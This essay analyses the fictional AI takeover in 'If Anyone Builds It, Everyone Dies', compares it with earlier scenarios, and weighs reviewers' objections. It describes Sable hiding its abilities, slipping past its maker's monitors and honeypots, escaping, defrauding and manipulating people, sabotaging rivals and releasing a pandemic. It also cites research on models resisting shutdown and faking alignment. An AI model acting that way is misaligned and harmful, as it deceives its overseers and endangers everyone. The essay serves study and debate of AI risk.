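# The Sable story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": why it was told and whether it helps the argument

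## The Sable story and the takeover scenarios before it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of building machines far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on this danger for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their thesis is the title, taken literally. They write on page 7, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, that if any group anywhere builds such a machine with techniques and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

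In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build such a machine himself, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later he had begun to doubt that it would reliably act in humanity's interests, and by 2003 he thought that making it do so was a hard problem.

The book has three parts. Part I, "Nonhuman Minds", gives the general argument that developers cannot choose what an advanced AI will want and that people would lose a conflict with one. Part II, "One Extinction Scenario", is a short piece of fiction in three chapters and a coda, in which an AI called Sable escapes its maker, gains power and ends humanity. In Part III, the authors propose preventing such an outcome through an international ban on developing more powerful AI, with monitoring of the computers that could train it.

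### Superintelligence, alignment, and what can be predicted

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into two abilities, predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of either kind. They leave out problems where human performance has little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play about as well as anyone could. The definition doesn't specify the mind's goals. A very capable mind could pursue almost any goal, which is why alignment matters.

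Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. According to the book, this is difficult because of how developers make modern AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they begin with billions of random numbers, the model's weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts each number slightly in whichever direction makes the right output more likely. After enough rounds the model gives intelligent answers, but nobody has written down why, and nobody can work it out from the numbers. Training also acts only on outward behaviour, so it may leave the model with inner preferences that matched its makers' wishes during training but differ from them in other situations.

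Yudkowsky and Soares use human taste as an analogy. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweetness because it led them to energy-rich food. We later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly odd way, and they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that those preferences would match ours. They use the word "want" to describe behaviour. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding winning moves, whatever goes on inside it.

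The most important distinction for Part II is between easy and hard calls, which *Resources for Introduction* gives as the title of the book's opening chapter. A hard call is a question about the future that nobody can answer well, such as what year a technology will arrive or what route it will take. An easy call is one whose answer hardly depends on the route. Yudkowsky and Soares define it in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, as a case where the endpoint is predictable because almost all pathways lead to it.

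A story about the future can be almost certain to get something wrong and still have a very likely ending. Suppose it rests on twenty independent choices by its author, each with a four-in-five chance of matching what really happens. The whole story then has about a one per cent chance of coming true. The chance of the ending is higher, because it is the sum of the chances of every path that leads there. A single story can't show how likely the ending is, because that also depends on all the paths nobody wrote down.

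### What happens in Part II

SuperSummary's chapter guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the fullest outline of the plot. In the chapter "Realization", a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an AI with a human-like long-term memory. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, and it reasons in strings of numbers, where earlier models used words. Galvanic tests it overnight on hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when the book came out. Sable spends part of the night on the problems and the rest gathering knowledge and improving how it thinks. Its thinking changes until the company's safeguards no longer recognise it, and Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants if it were free. It solves a few problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would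 attract attention. Galvanic is pleased, trains Sable further on the night's work, and releases it to corporate customers.

In "Expansion", the copies begin to act together, and one of them runs where nobody is watching. Sable gets money by theft, fraud and honest freelance work. It befriends lonely people, supplies criminals and influences lobbyists. It would like to make itself smarter but can't without risking its own goals, because it faces the alignment problem too. It sabotages rival AI projects but can't reach some military laboratories. Then it causes a pandemic, and people need its help to produce treatments. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead. Robots take over the work of the dead, and the survivors depend on Sable for their medicine and much of their economy.

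In "Ascension", three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand how it works. It rewrites itself, uses the gain to rewrite itself again, and becomes a superintelligence. It builds molecular machines, then so many power plants that their waste heat boils the oceans. Humanity dies, probably because Sable kills everyone outright, but possibly as a side effect of the construction. Sable turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes, and sends the probes to other stars.

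In the Coda, the authors say that the techniques behind Sable, Galvanic's precautions, Sable's strategy and the near-future date are all speculation. Their one real prediction is the ending: humanity has no chance against superintelligent AI if companies and countries keep racing to build it. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish. A person can't foresee its moves, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call".

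The "ending" that the Coda commits the authors to is only that people lose. They don't predict the molecular factories or the boiling oceans, though both are also in the last chapter. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, calls the chapter their best guess at what physics allows and the particular technologies speculative. The authors are more confident that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the physical limits, whatever the machines looked like.

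The story is still quite exact in places. Sable thinks 100 vectors (long lists of numbers, each roughly equivalent to a word or more) per second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, which comes to a little over a trillion vectors. In its notes on what its video version of the story changed, AI in Context quotes the book's comparison that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much, at one English word per vector. The figure gives a reader some sense of how much could happen in one unattended night. The Coda takes back this kind of detail forty pages later.

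### Earlier scenarios

Writers had been describing AI takeovers step by step for years before Sable. Lawfare places the book in a line of works on catastrophic AI that includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Both contain a takeover scenario. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could in turn build an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

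Bostrom, a philosopher, turned the idea into a sequence of four phases, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on his book, summarises. In the first, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily better at improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of the improving, and the intelligence explosion follows. In the third, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping from human control. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The AI itself takes over. Bostrom offers the phases as an illustration of how a takeover might go, without characters, companies or dates.

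For the middle of the scenario, he lists six "superpowers" that such an AI might use: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it greatly exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Sable uses all six abilities, though not always at that level.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same post, objected to an assumption behind all this, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule the world. His question applies equally to Sable, and also to the chess comparison in the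 Coda, because in chess only better thinking can win.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gave much more detail. *Life 3.0* opens with the story of the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, which Nautilus reprinted in September 2017 as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team switches on its AI, Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI but vastly faster. It completes its first redesign by ten, and by two in the afternoon the fifth version is far ahead of anything the team expected. That night it starts doing small paid tasks on an Amazon marketplace, earning more than two dollars for every dollar spent on computing, until the team is making about a million dollars a day. The team then starts an animation business, which after three months brings in over a hundred million dollars a day. Front companies sell a flood of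 inventions, news channels win the public's trust and begin to steer public opinion, and parties with an Omega-approved programme win elections in one country after another. In the end, a charitable alliance that the team controls replaces national governments.

But in the Omega story, people take over. The team keeps Prometheus "boxed", cut off from the internet, and doesn't sell computer games, despite the enormous market, because a game written by Prometheus might give it a way out. In a later chapter, under the heading "Prometheus Takes Over the World", Tegmark considers how the machine might escape its makers. He labels the Omega story fiction. The excerpt ends with a note containing questions for readers about whether anything like it could happen, whether they would want it to, and how they would write the ending.

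By 2022, writers could base takeover stories on real AI systems. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is a short story about a "hard takeoff", a rise from ordinary software to overwhelming power in very little time. Its first section is headed "1 Second". A researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, runs an automated search for better AI designs and reruns it to satisfy a fussy reviewer. An AI produced by the search takes over. *Clippy²*, a forum post about the story, describes an earlier AI accident in the story's world that led to international rules, though competition kept the research going. Branwen chose to use only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about, and an annotated version links the plot to the research literature. The story is dense with technical detail, but it is plainly labeled as a fictional short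 story meant to "help stretch your imagination".

Two more takeover scenarios appeared within months of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In February 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years". In the story, a company called OpenEye builds a model, U3, that automates AI research, hides its goals, and spreads beyond the company. It sets the great powers against each other and releases biological weapons. Most people die, though U3 keeps a small number alive in its care. The story describes laboratories, governments and the public mood in detail. Clymer presents it as a sample from the futures that worry him most, neither a prediction nor pure fantasy, and says he does not expect progress to be so fast.

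The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027" that April. It was written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and is the most detailed of these scenarios. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival month by month through 2027, as successive models take over more and more of the AI research. Supplements explain the reasoning on computing power, timing, security and the goals the AIs might develop. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with a model its own staff have reason to distrust, American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other, and the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops and retrains its systems under closer oversight, and a small group of people stays in control. The writers present the scenario as their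 best guess at how things might go, though some of them thought at the time that the key steps would probably come somewhat later than 2027.

### How Sable compares

Readers of these earlier scenarios would recognize much of the Sable story. An AI built by a leading company with competitors close behind conceals its aims while it is weak and gathers money and influence through ordinary channels. A pathogen is central to Clymer's story, the race ending of "AI 2027" and the Sable story. Mowshowitz points out that "AI 2027", like the Sable story, has an AI that reasons in something other than human language.

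The order of events in the Sable story is less familiar. In Bostrom's phases and in the Omega tale, the AI improves itself first and power comes afterwards. U3 and the later OpenBrain models also get their advantage from AI research that AIs have sped up. Sable, however, can't improve itself for three years. By the time it can, people already depend on it for their survival, so the intelligence explosion doesn't determine who wins.

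The Coda's prediction is about superintelligence, but Sable takes over before it becomes superintelligent, so the story makes a stronger claim. According to AI Frontiers, the authors suggest that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, since it could copy itself instantly, think faster and never rest. Mowshowitz considers Sable more capable than that and calls its many copies collectively superintelligent. In 2014 Bostrom made a claim close to the AI Frontiers reading, that human-level intelligence could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But he was describing a patient, unified agent without opponents. Sable has opponents for most of the story, so someone could accept the Coda and still doubt that Sable would overcome them.

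It is also unusual for a story as detailed as Sable's to appear in a book of argument. Branwen, Clymer and the AI Futures Project published free-standing pieces on the web, though Bostrom's and Tegmark's scenarios are in books of argument, like Sable's. The six chapters before Sable's story are meant to give the reasons, and Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website that their case rests on those arguments, not on the details of the story. In *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, they say that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several scenarios.

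Clymer also disclaims prediction, and Tegmark leaves even the ending to the reader. Only Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim the details of their story while insisting on its ending. "AI 2027" is nearly the opposite, a careful attempt to forecast the sequence of events that leaves the ending open. Events can therefore count against "AI 2027" in a way they can't count against Sable. If 2027 passes and no company has automated its research, that part of the forecast was wrong. If no AI ever has Sable's kind of memory or thinks in Sable's kind of numbers, everything Yudkowsky and Soares claimed could still be true. AI in Context's video dropped both features, partly to bring Sable closer to current language models, and kept the takeover. This shows that the plot works without them, but not that the ending is an easy call, because whoever retells a story also chooses how it ends.

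## Why the authors told a story and how they built it

Yudkowsky and Soares put a story in the middle of a book of argument for two reasons. A story can show how the abstract claims of Part I fit together in one course of events. It can also reach readers whom the claims alone don't persuade. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, the authors write that some people find the danger much more real once they have vividly imagined one path to ruin. In *One Extinction Scenario*, which introduces their online notes to Part II, they say that stories can be compelling in ways that "dry reason" can't, but warn against getting too fixated on any one of them.

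Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten stories, or even a hundred, might have been more convincing than one, because readers would see how many different routes end badly and how narrow the good ones are. They didn't have the time or space to include more.

The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives another reason to want several stories. A remedy for one disaster can make another worse. Restricting access to the strongest models makes sense if the danger is an AI that escapes, but it could backfire if the danger is a few people using AI to concentrate power. Ten variations on Sable wouldn't show this, because the AI would take over in all of them.

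### The design choices

Yudkowsky and Soares set the story close to the present because that was easier to write. A later start would have meant inventing more technology, which they thought would be distracting. They are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon, and they sketch other ways it could begin. A breakthrough in memory or learning might make AIs far more general, much as in Sable's case. Language models might stall for years, until researchers who had kept tinkering found a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy without a breakthrough, with people patching its misbehaviour as they went, until one ordinary day the AIs became capable of cutting humanity out if they acted together.

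Galvanic had to be both careful and careless. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that if the company took no precautions, readers might attribute Sable's success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies. So Galvanic has AI supervisors and honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to misbehave while its makers watch. Yudkowsky and Soares place the company towards the paranoid end of what they consider realistic. They add that the most reckless company is the one that matters, because if three laboratories hold back and a fourth doesn't, the fourth builds the superintelligence.

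Galvanic still fails, and they defend that too in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* They expect real companies to blunder sooner and more often, and recall being assured that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. They also say a more cautious Galvanic would have been harder to write about, since the AI would be smarter and escape later. They don't think the delay alone would change the outcome, because as long as nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, it will get more of what it wants by taking over, and a smart enough AI will notice this.

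In the same note they concede that the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity generally, is "one of the weakest points in the story". Galvanic could have seen that Sable was scheming and not wired so many chips together, or it could have waited years for a mature science of alignment. They probably mean that the chain of events is easiest to break here, not that the plot is hard to believe, since they have just said that real companies will do worse. They call it "the proper point of intervention". A sufficiently paranoid company would shut Sable down at the first warning signs. It might then try a few clever fixes, but if the signs persisted it would back off rather than keep adjusting until they disappeared. The disaster therefore depends on a decision that people could make differently, which is why the Coda predicts it only if the race continues.

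The story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic," according to the index to the notes. The choice also spares the authors the difficult question of whether several AIs of similar ability would fight, side with people or divide up the world. "AI 2027" addresses this question in its race ending. It hardly arises in the Sable story because Sable sabotages its rivals.

The middle of the story is deliberately slow. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that it would have been entirely plausible for Galvanic to just tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, taking the plot straight from the opening to superintelligence. But a sudden jump feels like cheating in fiction, even though history has them, as when the world woke to news of the atomic bomb in August 1945. Real events can also be too strange for fiction.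 They imagine a headline in which Galvanic launches a pornographic anime companion and wins a Defense Department contract while its best chatbot is identifying as Adolf Hitler. They say readers probably wouldn't have believed it, though it was a real headline about the company xAI and its chatbot Grok.

A slow story could make the argument stronger. If an AI that can't yet improve itself still wins, a faster one should win more easily. But this only persuades readers who believe the slow AI would win. Anyone who doubts that Sable could get through three years of opposition learns nothing from the story about what a superintelligence could do.

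The authors also tried to show that Sable has many options at each stage and that the plot follows one of them arbitrarily. That is why Sable gets money in several ways at once and cultivates such different kinds of people.

They wrote the last chapter partly to convey what is at stake. In their note on the ending, they link the machines in it to existing speculation, including proposals for drawing hydrogen out of stars as fuel and a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas on machines that copy themselves by consuming a planet's ecosystems. They say it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence could get to the limits of physics, but they think the consequences would very likely reach beyond the Earth.

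### Yudkowsky's earlier warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic", where "plausible" means that it sounds believable. They expect the real future to be full of messy details that would each be hard to believe in a story. They compare describing that future to explaining social media, globalisation and obesity to someone in 1925.

Yudkowsky had already written about the gap between what sounds likely and what is likely in two essays from 2007. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* he complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that a story is never a rational attempt at analysis, however diligent the writer, because the writer has to settle on one version of events and can't write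 "I don't know", even though a character can be ignorant. He illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45.

Yudkowsky also thought that fiction could do harm without anyone believing it. Hardly anyone treats *The Matrix* as prophecy, but people think of it first, and that determines which questions they ask. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped the work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention. He measured that work in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. He wrote that the capsules were a hundred-bit claim, and that people were considering it without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth discussing.

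The book meets some of these objections. Six chapters of argument come before Sable, and the Coda and the online notes admit the uncertainty that the story couldn't. The story's ending also avoids a distortion that Bostrom noticed and Yudkowsky's essay repeated. Films almost never show humanity suddenly going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The objection about framing is harder to meet, because a disclaimer doesn't stop people from remembering the vivid story instead. Yudkowsky has also adopted one practice he criticised. In 2007 he objected that *The Matrix* makes people picture a long struggle, "not a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers". Sable's struggle lasts three years, because an instant victory would have seemed less believable.

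The essay also suggests how to read the notes to Part II. Yudkowsky once caught himself protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had seemed weak only because he was "crippled". The character didn't exist, so Yudkowsky could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast. By that standard, Sable's near-term date is very weak evidence, because the authors chose it for convenience. Galvanic's blunders are stronger evidence, because the authors expect such blunders, though a reader still needs to know why they do.

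The other essay, *Burdensome Details*, is about the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it contains. Adding a detail can make a story sound more convincing but never makes it more probable, because everything in the story has to happen. Yudkowsky advised taking the details one by one and asking, "How do we know this detail?"

He relied on an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman carried out in July 1982 and published the following year. They recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The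 second event can't be more likely than the first, since it includes it. But the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion with the suspension and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

The pattern was the same among 245 students in Canada. They put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than a thousand people at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

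Each group saw only one version of the question. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters therefore couldn't have read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion", as they might have if they had seen both. The separate groups allow another explanation, which Nick Tarleton raised in the comments on the essay. Perhaps the invasion hadn't occurred to the first group, and the second group learned of a believable route to a suspension from the question. Its higher estimate would then be a reasonable response to new information, and the first group's mistake would be a failure of imagination.

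Sable's story might reasonably raise a reader's estimate of the risk if they had never thought of a way for software to gain power over people. But raising it because the three chapters tell a coherent story is the mistake that Yudkowsky described. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of judging its probability. Sable's story also follows a plan that succeeds, and they warned that scenarios favour a plan's success over its failure, because a plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

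### One path and many

For example, if a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

The words "if all the earlier ones have happened" matter. Yudkowsky has also criticised people who make an event look unlikely by splitting it into stages and multiplying the probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the probability of each stage has to assume that every earlier stage happened. He suspected that the forecaster Nate Silver had made this mistake about Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination, by picturing the candidate as he looked at the start and not as he would look after winning the early rounds. In the same way, an AI that had already escaped its makers and grown rich unnoticed would be more formidable than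 the one Galvanic thought it had, and its next step would be more likely than it looked on the first night.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main defence, though, is that ruin doesn't depend on any one story. Soares made this argument in 2022 in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and a disjunctive claim is true if any of several things happens. Some people thought Soares was predicting a narrow and peculiar outcome. He replied that most possible outcomes were ruin and that only a narrow course was safe.

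If there are ten independent routes to a takeover, each with only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten fail is again 0.8 to the tenth power, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent. If each route has a 5 per cent chance instead, the total falls to about 40 per cent, and it's hard to tell 5 per cent from 20 for something that has never happened.

The total depends even more on whether the routes are independent. If all ten also require a further assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the total falls to about 45 per cent. Twenty routes would raise it to just over 49 per cent, and even a hundred could not raise it above 50. So a hundred stories that all relied on the same assumption would not persuade a reader who doubted it.

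Sable's many options are of this kind. It could steal money if freelance work didn't earn enough, and turn to other allies if one let it down. But every option requires an AI that wants something its makers didn't intend and is capable enough to defeat people who resist it. The alternative openings change the date and speed of events but rely on the same two assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these assumptions in Part I, mainly in Chapter 4 on what an AI will want and Chapter 6 on whether people would lose. The "many paths" defence therefore depends on those chapters, and adding more paths to the story can't make up for a weakness in them.

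Several reasons may support the assumption about capability. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that an AI skilled in science and engineering could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and claims that many of them would be enough on their own. That makes it less likely that AI will stay at our level. It doesn't answer Ernest Davis's question about the elephant and the mouse, because all these advantages are mental.

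### The challenge to write another story

Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who find the Sable story unpersuasive to write their own similarly detailed story of how everything goes. They report that in the optimistic stories, the AI tends to be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

This is fair to ask of someone whose confidence is vague. A person who says "they'll fix it" and then has to write down who fixes it, and when, may find that they were counting on a company to give up a lead it had spent billions to gain. The request also corrects an imbalance, because it's easier to find flaws in somebody else's story than to write one without any.

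It works less well as a test of who is right. A ten-step story of survival, with each step 80 per cent likely, also has an 11 per cent chance of coming true, and that can't count against survival if it doesn't count against ruin. A sceptic could also use the argument from many paths, since people might keep control in more than one way, but would then have to show that those ways didn't share a weakness.

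The way the authors judge the entries is a bigger problem. They call an optimistic story unrealistic when its AI is easier to align than they argue in Chapter 4 or weaker than they argue in Chapter 6. Someone who rejects the Chapter 4 argument will naturally write a story in which alignment is easier, and the authors will call it unrealistic because of that disagreement. The one happy outcome that meets their criteria is in their own note on Galvanic, where the company sees the warnings and stops. It meets them because nobody in it builds a superintelligence, so it doesn't bear on the book's thesis.

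That thesis is also much stronger than its denial. A sceptic need only believe that a superintelligence might not kill everyone, which doesn't require describing the future in detail. The burden of proof stays with the people making the stronger claim. A reader can decline to write a story and ask for better reasons to believe Chapters 4 and 6.

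## What reviewers said for and against the story

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, rejects the book's thesis but recommends the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he calls the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience and describes Part II as "solid".

Shlegeris disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. He has some sympathy for the claim that one built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he expects that fairly powerful AIs will have been around for a while by then and that researchers will be used to seeing them misbehave, which would give people many chances to reduce the risk. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write almost nothing about this. They also leave it out of the Sable story, because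 they set the story close to the present. So the story illustrates the claim Shlegeris partly accepts, but doesn't address the one he rejects, that a better-prepared world would do no better.

Shlegeris also notes that Galvanic omits precautions he would take if he ran a ten-person team there and the rest of the company was reasonably cooperative. He doesn't think this hurts the argument much, because readers can treat Galvanic as an ordinary company rather than an unusually responsible one. But the authors wanted Galvanic to be careful to guard against a charge of cynicism, and they lose that protection if it is an ordinary company.

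Kelsey Piper recommends the book to anyone who doubts that a very intelligent machine could bring down humanity. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), she calls Part II a "sci-fi parable" and notes that its authors stress they aren't predicting this particular scenario. She didn't need convincing herself, because she is a parent. Young children lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that parents can text each other, and many plans for containing a superintelligence remind her of five-year-olds planning to steal cookies.

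Her comparison fits a superintelligence better than it fits Sable, which doesn't become one until the last chapter. If Sable had a parent's advantage over everyone else, it wouldn't need three years.

Shakeel Hashim, reviewing the book for the newsletter Transformer, disliked the prose more than the ideas. In his *Book Review* he complains of "torturous sentence structures", including the clause "but the researchers could not make it be true", which is about Sable. He thinks the "fantasy-novel flourishes" make the authors look less competent, which is a problem when they are asking for measures as drastic as an international ban backed by force. Shlegeris, a fan of Yudkowsky's fiction, enjoyed the writing throughout.

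### Fiction in place of evidence

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they answer those critics by responding to this book, which they consider the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. They say they looked in it for evidence and found that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story. The Sable story takes up one of the book's three parts. They think this reliance on fiction makes the book both weak and hard to answer, since it's difficult to identify the premises of an extended metaphor.

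They find the same fault in Part I. The chapter arguing that AIs will end up with the wrong goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Galvanic training an earlier AI called Mink. They say the chapter contains almost no empirical research.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they never offered the Sable story as proof. That is a fair defence of Part II, but it doesn't answer Mink's objection, because they put their proof in Part I, and a reader who looks there for evidence will find another story about Galvanic.

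On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied to the essay that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case its absence today would be weak evidence against the risk. Another pointed out that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a person who became superintelligent would also have preferences that other people don't share. This second reply applies well to the Sable story, because most of the plot would work just as well if Sable were greedy in an ordinary human way.

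The charity 80,000 Hours produced the AI in Context video about Sable. Its page of references for the video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, has a list headed "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?", which includes research on models that resist being shut down, realise they are being tested, or pretend to share their makers' aims. This research gives several of Sable's habits a basis in real systems, but it is much weaker support for the whole plot, in which one AI has all these habits and is good enough at them to defeat everyone. Barnett and colleagues also think that misbehaviour in current models is rare and recognisably human, which they see as evidence against the alien goals the book predicts.

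### The capability jump

Sable becomes dangerous in a single night. Galvanic has trained it with a new method, and nobody knows beforehand what it will be able to do.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the writers of "AI 2027", thought the story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", but was unsure whether this was because of "a literary failure" or a difference in assumptions. The forum writer Raemon quotes both remarks in *The title is reasonable* (2025). According to Shlegeris's account of the dispute, Alexander also found it unrealistic that running an AI on many machines in parallel would improve it so much so quickly.

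Raemon replies that Yudkowsky and Soares "bent over backwards" to write one of the least science-fictional stories possible about superintelligence. He thinks the jump is roughly what one would expect if current trends continued. He adds that anyone who finds the story crazy has to believe something equally strange, that long-standing trends are about to stop. That is a good answer to someone who expects AI to stall, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who helped write a scenario in which AI improves extraordinarily fast.

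Shlegeris objects more narrowly to how Galvanic adds machines, though he accepts that a new method might bring rapid gains. In the story, Galvanic discovers that Sable improves with more machines and then increases the number enormously in one go. Shlegeris thinks a real company would add them in stages, if only for practical engineering reasons, and so would see some intermediate versions of Sable first. He doubts that this would have saved anyone, given how incautious he expects companies to be.

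In the discussion under Raemon's post, one critic argued that the number of machines was only part of the problem. Galvanic is impressed when Sable, which could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, proves some modest theorems, so the company must be badly wrong about what it has built. The story also shows little sign of the slightly weaker AIs that should have come before Sable. Sable's night of work takes 3.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million to $13 million at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. If AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis for that price, somewhat weaker systems would already be doing valuable work in many other fields, perhaps including safety research.

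Defenders of the story answered that a smooth trend consists of many small jumps, and that companies often at least double the computing power behind a method once it works. They also noted that the story has no exact date. If it takes place ten years from now, progress before then has been slower than in "AI 2027", and one large jump needn't break the trend. But ten more years of progress would make it even odder that AI has changed so little before Sable arrives.

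Clara Collier makes a broader objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk. She says the Sable chapters give a major role to "fast takeoff", which she defines as a rapid, sharp rise from below human ability to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. She says the authors never defend this idea, and she counts two sentences on it in the introduction. Without a sudden jump of this kind, she argues, people could learn from weaker AIs and would have more than one chance to get alignment right.

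The AI safety researcher Max Harms disagrees with Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately gave Sable very little ability to improve itself until humanity had already lost, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He also thinks gradual progress wouldn't give people a second chance. They could learn a lot from weaker AIs, as engineers learn from earlier spacecraft before trying to deflect an asteroid, but they would still be facing an AI able to take over for the first time.

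Harms and Collier are partly talking about different things. He was answering an earlier version of her review, which complained about an "intelligence explosion". The current version says "fast takeoff" instead. Harms is right about Sable on the intelligence explosion. But the story does contain a fast takeoff by Collier's definition, even though the authors chose to slow down the middle of the plot, because Sable goes from being Galvanic's product to being an adversary the company doesn't understand in a single night.

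The AI in Context video partly fixes this. AI in Context list eight changes from the book and say they made six of them partly to bring the story closer to current AI. Their Sable is a scaled-up language model that runs as many separate copies, whereas the book's Sable is one mind spread across all the chips. Their version also has no special method that makes it better on more machines. They say they wanted to show that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily need a major technical breakthrough, and that they weren't criticising the book's realism.

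Even so, the video seems to keep the jump. 80,000 Hours' list about the story's realism includes a "single run that yielded huge progress", with a report on OpenAI's o1 model as the example. The video leaves out the book's explanation for Sable's sudden rise, but its makers apparently still thought that a sudden rise needed support.

### Why Sable wants to survive

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025), by a reader with a background in academic social science and national security, raises a different problem. The reviewer accepts the argument of Part I that AIs will have strange desires that nobody can predict, but notes that in Part II Sable strongly wants something quite predictable, to survive. The reviewer asks why an AI should care about its own survival if training can produce one that doesn't care whether people survive.

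To explain why Sable would resist being shut down, commenters gave the standard answer that survival is useful for almost any other goal. An AI that wants to watch a good film, for example, can't do so after someone has switched it off.

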